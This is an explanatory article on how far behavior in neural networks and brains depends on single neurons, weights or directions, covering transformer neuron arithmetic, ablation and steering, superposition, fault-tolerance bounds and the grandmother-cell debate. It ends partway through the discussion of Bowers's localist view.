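# How much behavior hinges on individual units in neural networks, and what this means for steering and fragility

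## Neurons, directions and weights, and what it means for a behavior to depend on one

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps until the outputs come out right. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights linking hundreds of thousands of small computing elements called neurons. Programmers don't assign jobs to the neurons, so to learn which parts of a model produce a given behavior, researchers have to record the parts' activity, remove them or alter them, much as neuroscientists do with brains. Researchers still disagree about how small a part can matter.

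*Neuron Persona Library*, a searchable online collection, covers all 442,368 neurons in the open model Qwen3-8B. For each neuron, it contains the model's replies to "Who are you?" with that neuron alone pushed up and with it alone pushed down. Without either change, the model identifies itself as Qwen, developed by Alibaba Cloud. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, the reply was "I am a smallpox virus." The model identified itself as someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 altered cases, about 4 percent.

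Yet most neurons hardly seem to matter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the tested neuron activations on each token (a word or a piece of one) in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by 2.9 percent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong.

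The deletion result shows that most neurons are dispensable on any one token, not that the model could do without them altogether. Which neurons are weak changes from token to token, so Tigges and colleagues never removed the same 92 percent throughout. Their model is also a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, and they deleted nothing from one always-active group. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran the test on 23 open models with the same 2.9 percent allowance. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest version to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

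Even so, the contrast is real, and it arises largely because pushing a neuron and removing it test different things. Understanding why requires a rough picture of how a network works.

### What a neuron does in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and then revises that vector layer by layer. The running vector is the token's *residual stream*. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

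$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. After the last layer the model converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next.

The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP blocks. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons in each. Many current models, Llama and OLMo among them, use a gated design known as SwiGLU, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out its arithmetic. Every neuron has three vectors of weights. Two of them, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$, each form a dot product with the normalized stream $x$, which measures how far $x$ points along that vector. The neuron then computes

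$$z = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x).$$

Swish returns nearly zero for strongly negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the gate can shut the neuron off. The result $z$ is the neuron's *activation*, one number per token that can be positive or negative. The block multiplies $z$ by the third vector, $w_{\text{out}}$, and adds the product to the stream.

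That third vector is the neuron's *write direction*. It stays fixed after training, so the text affects only how much of the vector the neuron adds, and with which sign. This is why Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

### Three sizes of unit

A *weight* is a single entry in a vector or matrix, and it is the smallest thing one can change. One neuron has on the order of ten thousand weights. Changing one entry of its write direction alters how strongly the neuron pushes one coordinate of the stream, and nothing else about the neuron.

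A *direction* is a line through the space of possible activations. For example, researchers may find that moving along one direction in the residual stream makes a model's answers more polite. Every neuron's write direction is a direction in this sense, but a direction need not correspond to any part of the architecture. The stream's component along a direction $u$ is the sum of $z_j\,(w_j \cdot u)$ over all the neurons so far, plus whatever attention and the original token contributed. A neuron contributes whenever it is active and its write direction is not exactly perpendicular to $u$.

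Suppose 2,000 neurons are each active at 0.5, and each has a write direction that overlaps with $u$ by 0.02. Each adds 0.01, and together they add 20. Deleting one of them lowers the total from 20 to 19.99. Adding a vector of length 20 along $-u$ wipes it out in a single step. People describe both as "changing one thing", though the second cancels the work of 2,000 neurons. (The theory of why networks might store things this way comes in the next section.)

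Whether a computation looks concentrated depends partly on the coordinates used to measure it. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". About 200 neurons, with the others held at their average values, reproduced the preference almost perfectly. Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP output, each of which mixes all the neurons of a layer, had to be about 100 times larger. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately but not on each output coordinate, and they suggest that this makes training somewhat more likely to align useful quantities with neurons.

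### Removing and pushing

*Ablation* means removing a unit's contribution while the model runs. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some body of text. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. But they generally prefer *patching*, which means running the model on a second prompt that differs in one respect ("The Louvre is in" instead of "The Colosseum is in"), saving the unit's activation, and inserting it into the run on the first prompt.

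*Steering* adds a vector to the activations. To steer through one neuron, we add a multiple of its write direction, regardless of what the gate would have done. The size of the multiple matters a lot. The pushes in the persona library start at 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream at that layer, and drop to 1.0, 0.75 or 0.5 times only if the reply is incoherent. At those strengths, the added vector is about as long as the rest of the stream combined, so the count of odd replies alone cannot show how much of the effect is due to the particular neuron and how much to the size of the push.

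In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put ablation and steering on one scale, using pairs of prompts that call for opposite answers. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its own value for the current prompt, −1 gives it the value it has on the opposite prompt, and 0 puts it halfway between the two. Doses below −1 overshoot the opposite value, as strong steering does. The dose that zero ablation or mean ablation delivers depends on the data, so two studies that both "removed" a neuron may have changed it in quite different ways.

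To measure general damage, researchers often use *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next token, on average, as if it were picking among ten equally likely ones. If the loss rises 2.9 percent from 2.0, perplexity goes from about 7.4 to 7.8, which a user would hardly notice. By contrast, in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) zeroed five carefully chosen units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.88 to about 1.5 million. They also asked a 70-billion-weight model for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one chosen unit removed, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three. They count more than 1.1 billion "neurons" in a model with 72 billion weights, far too many for MLP hidden units alone, so their definition differs somewhat from the one above.

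### Four claims, and a toy model

"This neuron controls that behavior" can mean at least four things, none of which guarantees another. The neuron may be *selective*, responding to one kind of input and little else. It may be *necessary*, so that removing it stops the behavior, or *sufficient*, so that changing it alone produces the behavior. Its effect may also be *specific*, so that changing the neuron leaves the model's other behavior intact.

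A model with three neurons is enough to distinguish some of them. Its neurons have activations A, B and C, its score is A + B + C − 1.5, and it answers yes when the score is above zero. All three activations are 1 on inputs where yes is correct and 0 on inputs where no is correct. If the two kinds of input are equally common, each neuron's average activation is 0.5.

| Correct answer | Change | A | B | C | Score | Output |
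|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| yes | zero-ablate A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| yes | zero-ablate A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | no |
| yes | mean-ablate A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| no | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | no |
| no | set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| no | push A to 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |

Neuron A is perfectly selective. It is not necessary, because any two of the three neurons keep the answer at yes. It is sufficient, because pushing it to 2 produces a yes even if B and C are inactive. An experimenter who only ablates single neurons would conclude that A does nothing, while one who only steers would conclude that A is the neuron responsible for yes.

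The table's results need some qualification. Setting A to 1, the highest value it reaches on its own, does not flip the answer; only a push outside its natural range does (a dose of −3 on the scale of Ahmad and colleagues). Whether a unit is sufficient therefore depends on how strongly it is pushed. The pair A and B also looks necessary under zero ablation but dispensable under mean ablation. Specificity can't be measured until the model has a second output. If the model also switched to French whenever A exceeded 1.5, pushing A to 2 would still produce a yes, but in French.

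Sufficiency and necessity can differ even without unnatural pushes. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a general version for any score that adds up contributions in this way. Patching a neuron from another prompt changes the score by the neuron's weight times the difference between its activations on the two prompts. Ablating it changes the score by its weight times its activation on the current prompt. Neither quantity limits the other. In Khemais's example, the score on the current prompt is −1, and each of several neurons has weight 1, activation −0.5 on this prompt and activation 1 on the other. Patching any one of them raises the score from −1 to 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating any one raises it only to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Each of these neurons is therefore sufficient but not necessary, at activations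 it takes in ordinary use.

Conversely, a component can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two to produce "Prize". Corrupting the head's output removes the answer. But in a run on random words, restoring the head's output alone does not bring "Prize" back, because the neuron also requires "Peace" as input.

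Real units tend to fall between these cases. Ahmad and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct judge whether statements were true or false. When they gave one neuron the value it had on the opposite statement, the model's margin for the correct verdict, summed over a true and a false statement, fell by about 53 percent, from 7.78 to 3.67. That is a large share for one neuron out of hundreds of thousands, but the margin stayed positive, so on average the model still preferred the correct verdict.

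*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) describes two cases that differ in specificity. Pushing one neuron in Qwen3-4B by a calibrated amount switched replies from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts. Pushing it harder still switched the language but made the text incoherent. The other case is a single very large weight. Removing it breaks the whole model without bringing out any particular behavior, so the weight is necessary for nearly everything the model does but isn't specific to any one behavior.

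Each kind of evidence can test only some of the four claims. Recording activations while the model runs undisturbed tests selectivity. Ablation tests necessity, but only for the replacement value and prompts the experimenter chose. Steering tests sufficiency at the strength applied. Patching an activation into a run that lacks the behavior also tests sufficiency. An edit to the weights tests necessity if it removes something and sufficiency if it adds a behavior. Khemais shows that deleting a single component's contribution in the weights gives the same result on any given input as deleting it during the run. Further training usually changes many weights, so it provides little evidence about one unit unless the experimenter confines the change to that unit or reverses it there afterwards. Testing specificity always requires a second measurement, either of perplexity or of performance on unrelated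 tasks.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, so an average effect over a set of prompts does not establish it. They also argue that steering identifies a variable that can control the model's behavior, but the model itself may not use that variable. They annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half were worded so that they could be read as claiming more than the method supported.

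## Theory: when networks spread information and when they concentrate it

How much a single neuron can matter depends partly on how many neurons represent each item. In a *localist* code, each item has its own neuron. In a *dense distributed* code, each item is a pattern across roughly half of the neurons, and in a *sparse* code, across only a few. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) gives a computer keyboard as an example of a localist code, since each letter has its own key. ASCII, which computers use for text, is dense because each character is a string of ones and zeros.

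With 1,000 neurons that are each either on or off, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Code | Neurons active per item | Possible patterns | Average overlap of two random patterns | Cost of losing one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| localist | 1 | 1,000 | almost none | one item disappears |
| sparse | 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 0.1 neurons | 1% of items each lose a tenth of their pattern |
| dense | 500 | 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ | 250 neurons | half of all items each lose 0.2% of their pattern |

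A network couldn't safely use all 2.6 × 10²³ sparse patterns, though. If one of the ten active neurons stops firing, the remaining nine fit 991 patterns, and their activity doesn't show which is correct. A code tolerates damage only if it leaves most of its patterns unused. The number of possible patterns also differs from the number a network can store and recall. Földiák rates dense codes low on storage, and Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, likewise report that sparse coding can raise the capacity of some associative memories, which retrieve a stored pattern from a cue.

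A localist code does not have to be fragile either. Földiák points out that if a neuron works 99 percent of the time, at least one of two copies works 99.99 percent of the time, provided they fail independently.

### Graceful degradation and its price

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) made an influential case for distributed codes in *Distributed Representations*, arguing in part that these codes help networks generalize. If a network represents chimpanzees and gorillas as similar patterns of activity, teaching it that chimpanzees like onions also changes its output for gorillas, because many of the same connections serve both. In a localist network, where each concept has its own neuron, the gorilla neuron's connections would not change.

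They also showed that broadly tuned neurons can be more accurate than narrowly tuned ones. If each neuron is active whenever a point falls inside its own zone of radius $r$, the set of active neurons changes each time the point crosses the edge of a zone, and bigger zones mean more crossings. With $n$ neurons and $k$ dimensions, accuracy is proportional to $nr^{k-1}$, so in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. This works only if few points are present at once, because when points crowd together, many combinations of them activate the same neurons.

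Distributed codes also tend to fail gradually under damage, which researchers call *graceful degradation*. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to map 20 written words to their meanings through 20 intermediate neurons, each used for many words, and it was right 99.9 percent of the time. Removing any one of these neurons typically made several words slightly less reliable but didn't wipe out any single word. In 10,000 tests with one neuron missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were the exact meaning of another word.

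A simplified version of the network shows why the damage is small. Each intermediate neuron responds to $w$ words and supports every element of meaning that any of those words has. An element switches on only if all $u$ active intermediate neurons support it. If a share $p$ of words have a given element, it wrongly switches on with probability

$$f = \left[1-(1-p)^{w-1}\right]^u.$$

With $p = 0.1$, $w = 5$ and $u = 10$, that is about 0.00002. Losing one of the ten neurons roughly triples it to about 0.00007, which is still tiny.

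However, distributed patterns are hard to tell apart when several are active at once. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 represent "cat", 3 and 4 "dog", 1 and 3 "cow", and 2 and 4 "pig". Cat and dog together activate all four neurons, and so do cow and pig, so the two pairs can't be distinguished. Psychologists call this the *superposition catastrophe*. Hinton and colleagues knew of the problem and proposed separate groups of neurons for separate roles, such as the one who likes and the thing liked. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and coworkers argued instead that the problem favors selective neurons. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), they trained a network to hold several words at once and found that it learned localist codes for letters and words, and that it learned more of these codes when it had to hold more words.

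In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) then varied the task. Their networks had 200 hidden neurons and learned to repeat three-letter words, either one at a time or in lists, from a vocabulary of 30 or 300. Selective neurons appeared only with lists from the large vocabulary. Networks trained on lists from the small vocabulary repeated familiar words using distributed codes, apparently by favoring words they had seen before, and failed badly on new ones. So distributed codes can handle several items at once, but in these networks they generalized poorly, which is the reverse of what is usually expected.

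Bowers and colleagues also removed the selective neurons one at a time. On average, the network then failed on 25 percent of the words containing the neuron's letter and on almost none of the others. But removing one neuron for "i" made it fail on every word with an "i", while removing another that was more selective for "i" caused no failures on those words. Some removals were harmless because other neurons were selective for the same letter, but this doesn't explain all of them, since removing the only neuron selective for "x" was harmless too. A few neurons were instead *less* active for one letter. Removing one of these made the network fail on 97 percent of the words without a "v", a group that includes most words. This dependence on a single neuron arose through training, in a network of only 200 hidden neurons.

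### Superposition: more features than neurons

A transformer's residual stream also has to hold many things at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks do this by giving each *feature*, a property of the input such as "this text is in French", its own direction. A space with $n$ dimensions fits only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but if small overlaps are acceptable, the number that fit grows exponentially with $n$. *Superposition* here means storing more features than there are dimensions.

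So many fit because random directions in a large space are already nearly perpendicular. Their dot product is a sum of $n$ small terms that are as often negative as positive, so the terms mostly cancel and the sum is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. In 4,096 dimensions that is $1/64$, or about 0.016. The chance that a random pair overlaps by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$, and $N$ directions make about $N^2/2$ pairs, so at least about $e^{n\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions fit with no overlap above $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192.

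The overlaps cause interference. With 40 features active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, a readout of an inactive feature gives about $\sqrt{40}/64$, or 0.1, where it should give 0. A threshold can remove this error. With 4,000 features active, the false reading is about 1, as large as the reading for an active feature. Interference in superposition therefore stays small only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

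*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, recovers the first feature from $h$ and the second from $-h$. It fails only when both are present, so the total expected squared error is $2p^2$. Using the number for one feature and always guessing "absent" for the other gives an error of $p$. If each feature is present 1 percent of the time, that is 50 times the error from sharing. The nonlinearity is essential because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

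Small networks find such arrangements through training. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. In larger versions, the most important features were the last to share their dimensions as features became rarer. The toy models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also represented frequent features more strongly than rare ones. The theory therefore predicts that common and important features get dimensions to themselves while rare ones share. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results would carry over to real networks, and in 2026 other researchers challenged the theory's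 account of large language models, as a later section describes.

Deleting one neuron barely weakens a direction spread over many neurons, as in the earlier example of 2,000, but under superposition it also slightly disturbs many other features. Pushing along the direction disturbs other features too. In 4,096 dimensions, a push of 64 times a feature's normal strength shifts a typical unrelated feature by about as much as that feature's normal activity. Strong steering should therefore be less specific than weak steering, even with a perfectly chosen direction.

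### Why neurons are not just any directions

Nothing in this geometry favors neurons over other directions. The coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match would give a model with identical outputs.

The hidden neurons of an MLP block are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. If two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, a ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0). The ReLU leaves this unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In general, adjusting the surrounding matrices can't compensate for such a rotation. Elhage and colleagues call these coordinates a *privileged basis*. It makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

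Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition would make such neurons unavoidable, but they can also arise without it. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, so both neurons respond to both features although the features don't overlap. They also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights happened to attach several features to one neuron, and training left them there even though the network had neurons to spare. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a confound in measuring polysemanticity, which is that a neuron may seem to respond to unrelated concepts only because they share a word, as the two senses of "bank" do.

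Deleting a polysemantic neuron can do damage even without superposition. In the 45-degree example, suppose only the first feature is present, at strength 1. Deleting one neuron lowers that feature's reading to 0.5 and gives the absent feature a reading of magnitude 0.5.

### When one contribution dominates a sum

Redundancy in a network often comes from adding up many small contributions. Suppose 10,000 neurons each add either +1 or −1 to a total, independently and with equal chances. The total's typical size is √10,000, or 100, so removing one neuron changes it by about 1 percent.

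If one contribution is 1,000 times larger than the others, the other 9,999 still add up to about 100, so removing the large one cuts the total's typical size by a factor of ten. One contribution among $N$ has to be about $\sqrt{N}$ times larger than the rest to match their combined size. For the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, that would be about 665 times. A bigger network is therefore harder to disrupt through one neuron only if its largest contributions don't grow faster than the square root of its size.

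Removing a very large value can also do harm indirectly, because transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block processes it. If 4,095 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 1,000, the rescaling shrinks all the others about sixteenfold. Deleting the large coordinate therefore makes every other coordinate reach the next block about sixteen times larger than in training. Real models contain single weights, called "super weights", whose removal is comparably destructive (see the section on removing units).

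### What proofs and training guarantee

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, proved how many neurons a network can lose without retraining. In the simplest case there is one hidden layer, and each neuron's activation lies between 0 and 1. The network's error never exceeds $\varepsilon'$, and its user can accept an error of $\varepsilon$. Silencing a neuron moves the output by at most the largest output weight, $w_{\max}$, so the network tolerates any loss of up to

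$$N_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{w_{\max}}$$

neurons. If the slack is 0.05 and no weight exceeds 0.001, any 50 neurons can fail. Raise a single weight to 0.06 and the guarantee drops to zero, although the other neurons are as dispensable as before. The bound is tight, because an adversary could remove the neurons with the largest weights on an input where all of them are fully active.

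The guarantee weakens quickly as layers are added. Each later layer can multiply the error by the product of its number of working neurons, its largest incoming weight and the steepness of its activation function. With 1,000 neurons per layer, a largest weight of 0.01 and a steepness of 1, the worst-case error grows tenfold per layer. Actual errors mostly cancel out. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) bounded the expected error when some neurons fail, but conceded that even this bound can be too pessimistic for the average case. These results are of little use for predicting whether a given language model will survive a given deletion, but they do show that the danger lies in large weights and early layers.

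El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also consider neurons that send arbitrary values, which they call "Byzantine". If nothing limits those values, no network can tolerate even one such neuron, since a large enough value will push the output past any error limit. Ablation resembles an ordinary failure, while a strong steering push is closer to a Byzantine one. This partly explains why removing a neuron can have little effect even when steering it has a large one. A transformer's rescaling keeps the stream's overall size fixed, but a big enough push still outweighs everything else in it. The theorem guarantees only a wrong output, so it doesn't explain why pushing one neuron in Qwen3-4B produced fluent Chinese.

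Ordinary training does little to prevent single points of failure. It computes the loss with every neuron working, so a network that relies on one neuron scores as well as an otherwise identical network with a backup. In theory, weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, slightly favors one strong neuron over several weaker copies. Splitting a weight of 1 into two weights of 0.5 reduces the penalty, but each extra neuron also needs its own input weights, which add to it. When the gate of a SwiGLU neuron is wide open, the neuron's output is roughly proportional to the product of the lengths of its three weight vectors. If eight copies share the work equally, each needs vectors half as long, since ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. Each copy then incurs a quarter of the original penalty, so all eight together incur twice the original. Whether weight decay has this effect in trained models is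 an empirical question.

*Dropout*, which switches off a random share of neurons at each training step, comes closer to a direct penalty. If losing a certain neuron would raise the loss by $\Delta$, dropping it with probability $q$ adds about $q\Delta$ to the average training loss, so training tends to build in backups. But dropout controls the average loss, not the worst case. At a rate of 10 percent, five particular neurons are dropped together about once in 100,000 draws, so a network that can lose any four of them but fails when all five are dropped incurs almost no penalty. Dropout on neurons also doesn't test the loss of single weights or the effect of pushing a neuron far beyond its normal range.

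Designers can explicitly train a network to be more tolerant of failures. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, derived a bound on the error that small random failures cause and turned it into a training penalty that makes a network more tolerant of them. The bound relies on neighboring neurons in a layer behaving alike, and it covers neurons that fail at random, not ones an attacker picks.

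## Recordings from brains and the dispute over sparse and distributed coding

Localist, sparse and dense codes are all possible in theory, so neuroscientists have recorded from individual neurons to find out which of them brains use. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that perception ends in single neurons, which he called *gnostic units*, that each represent one familiar thing, such as a particular face or object. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the idea partly to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found that neurons in the later stages of visual cortex respond to more complex patterns than neurons in the earlier stages. Konorski supposed that this progression continues until it reaches gnostic units.

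The better-known name, "grandmother cell", comes from a humorous story Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother and destroys all of them in one patient. The patient still understands what a mother is but can't remember his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Even in this story, thousands of neurons represent one person, and Gross's definition of a *grandmother cell* also allows for many copies, so losing one or two might not matter.

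Horace Barlow's "neuron doctrine" of 1972 differs from this idea, though the two are easy to confuse. According to Gross, Barlow thought a single neuron could not represent everything about a percept. In *Single Units and Sensation*, Barlow proposed that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. This is a sparse code, in the terms of the previous section. In his account, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as a word does, so a percept is more like a sentence. Barlow also held that faster firing means greater certainty that a neuron's preferred pattern is present.

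Gross's laboratory found neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, that respond selectively to hands or faces. Konorski took them as confirmation of his theory. But even the most selective face neurons usually fired for several faces, with varying strength, and Gross thought it more likely that groups of neurons identify a face than that single neurons do.

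### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, because it requires electrodes inside the brain. But surgeons implant electrodes in some patients with severe epilepsy to find where seizures start. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight such patients over 21 sessions. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for forming memories. The researchers recorded 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from clusters of neurons whose activity they couldn't separate.

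Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers counted a signal as responding if its firing rose more than five standard deviations above its usual level. In later sessions, they showed three to eight different pictures of each thing that had triggered a response. In these sessions, 132 of the 993 signals responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8 percent of the pictures.

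A neuron that fires for one photograph of Jennifer Aniston might be responding to her pose or the background. To rule this out, Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured how well a signal separated all the pictures of one person or thing from the rest. The score is the probability that a random picture of that person or thing produces a stronger response than a random picture of anything else, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They called a response *invariant* if it scored higher for the pictures of one person or thing than for each of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Of the 132 responsive signals, 51 had invariant responses, with a median score of 0.94.

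One neuron in the hippocampus scored 1, firing for all seven pictures of Aniston alone and for none of the other 80 pictures, which included some of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A third patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and one cluster of that patient's neurons responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". These neurons seem to have responded to what the patient thought the picture showed, although the two buildings presumably look alike too.

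Researchers now often call these neurons *concept cells*, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each one stands for a single person. Eight of the 51 signals responded to two people, or to a person and an object. They also reasoned that if they could find one of a neuron's triggers in a 30-minute session, which can test only a tiny fraction of what a patient knows, the neuron probably had others.

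### Why one selective neuron implies many

That last argument can be put into numbers. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues define a neuron's sparseness $a$ as the share of all the things a person can recognize that make the neuron respond. Suppose a neuron responds to $s$ out of $S$ pictures, and every value of $a$ was equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives the probability density

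$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}.$$

For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value of $a$ is 1 percent and the average is about 2 percent. An adult can recognize perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, so even 1 percent is 100 to 300 kinds. A neuron that responds to only one picture in the experiment could easily respond to hundreds of other objects.

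Waydo and colleagues combined 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients, including the many signals that never responded. They concluded that $a$ most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 percent, with an average estimate of 0.54 percent under the five-standard-deviation rule. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so a typical picture would activate about 5 million of them, and each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 different things. The 2005 figures imply a similar value. If 13 percent of signals respond, each to 2.8 percent of the pictures, a signal chosen at random responds to about 0.4 percent of them.

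The two extremes are easy to rule out. In an average session the researchers recorded 42 signals and showed 88 pictures, which makes 3,696 pairs. If each thing had only one neuron out of a billion, they would expect about four matches in a million sessions. If instead each neuron had only one trigger out of 10,000 things, they would expect 0.37 responsive signals per session. They actually found 7.9, about 20 times as many. (The second comparison exaggerates somewhat, because the pictures weren't a random selection of what the patients knew.)

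The estimate of 5 million is much less certain. Several of its assumptions push in different directions:

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| All the recorded neurons help represent objects | Fewer neurons do the job, and each is less selective. Leaving out half of the unresponsive ones raises the average from 0.54 to 0.9 percent. |
| The recorded neurons are typical of the region | An electrode bundle in the hippocampus may have 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers usually detect one to five. If the silent ones are extremely selective, the true figure is lower. |
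| The pictures are typical of what a patient knows | Celebrities and relatives may set off more responses than less familiar things, so the true figure is lower. |
| The neurons signal what a thing is | If they signal that a thing is recent or familiar, each might respond to one or a few of the hundreds of things that the memory system is currently tracking. |

The model also assumes that all neurons are equally selective, which doesn't fit the data very well. At 0.54 percent, it predicts an average of 15.9 responsive signals per session, which together respond to 17.9 pictures. The actual averages were 7.9 signals and 16.4 pictures. Waydo and colleagues considered this good agreement, given how much the sessions varied. But half the predicted number of signals responded to nearly the predicted number of pictures, which suggests that some neurons have many triggers while others have very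 few.

### The case for localist coding

In 2009 Jeffrey Bowers, who later trained the word-learning networks described in the previous section, argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* that neuroscientists had dismissed localist codes too quickly. In his version, a neuron codes for one familiar thing, such as a person, a word or a kind of object. Several neurons may code for the same thing, and each may also respond weakly to similar things. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he adds that recognition happens when the neuron's firing passes a threshold, so these weak responses don't change what the neuron codes for.

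Bowers's critics found this distinction hard to test. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, illustrate it with a well-known computer model of reading that has one unit for each word. Showing the model "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", but deleting the unit for "time" stops the model from treating "time" as a word. Its knowledge of each word is therefore localist, even though several units are active at once. They point out that recordings measure activity, while Bowers's claim is about where knowledge is stored, and both localist and distributed storage can produce activity in many neurons.

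They also object to Bowers's suggestion that the 50 to 150 stimuli in the sparseness estimates for each neuron might all be views of the same person. But $a$ is the share of distinct things that a neuron responds to. If each neuron responded to exactly one thing, a sparseness of 0.2 percent would mean that the patient could recognize only 500 things.

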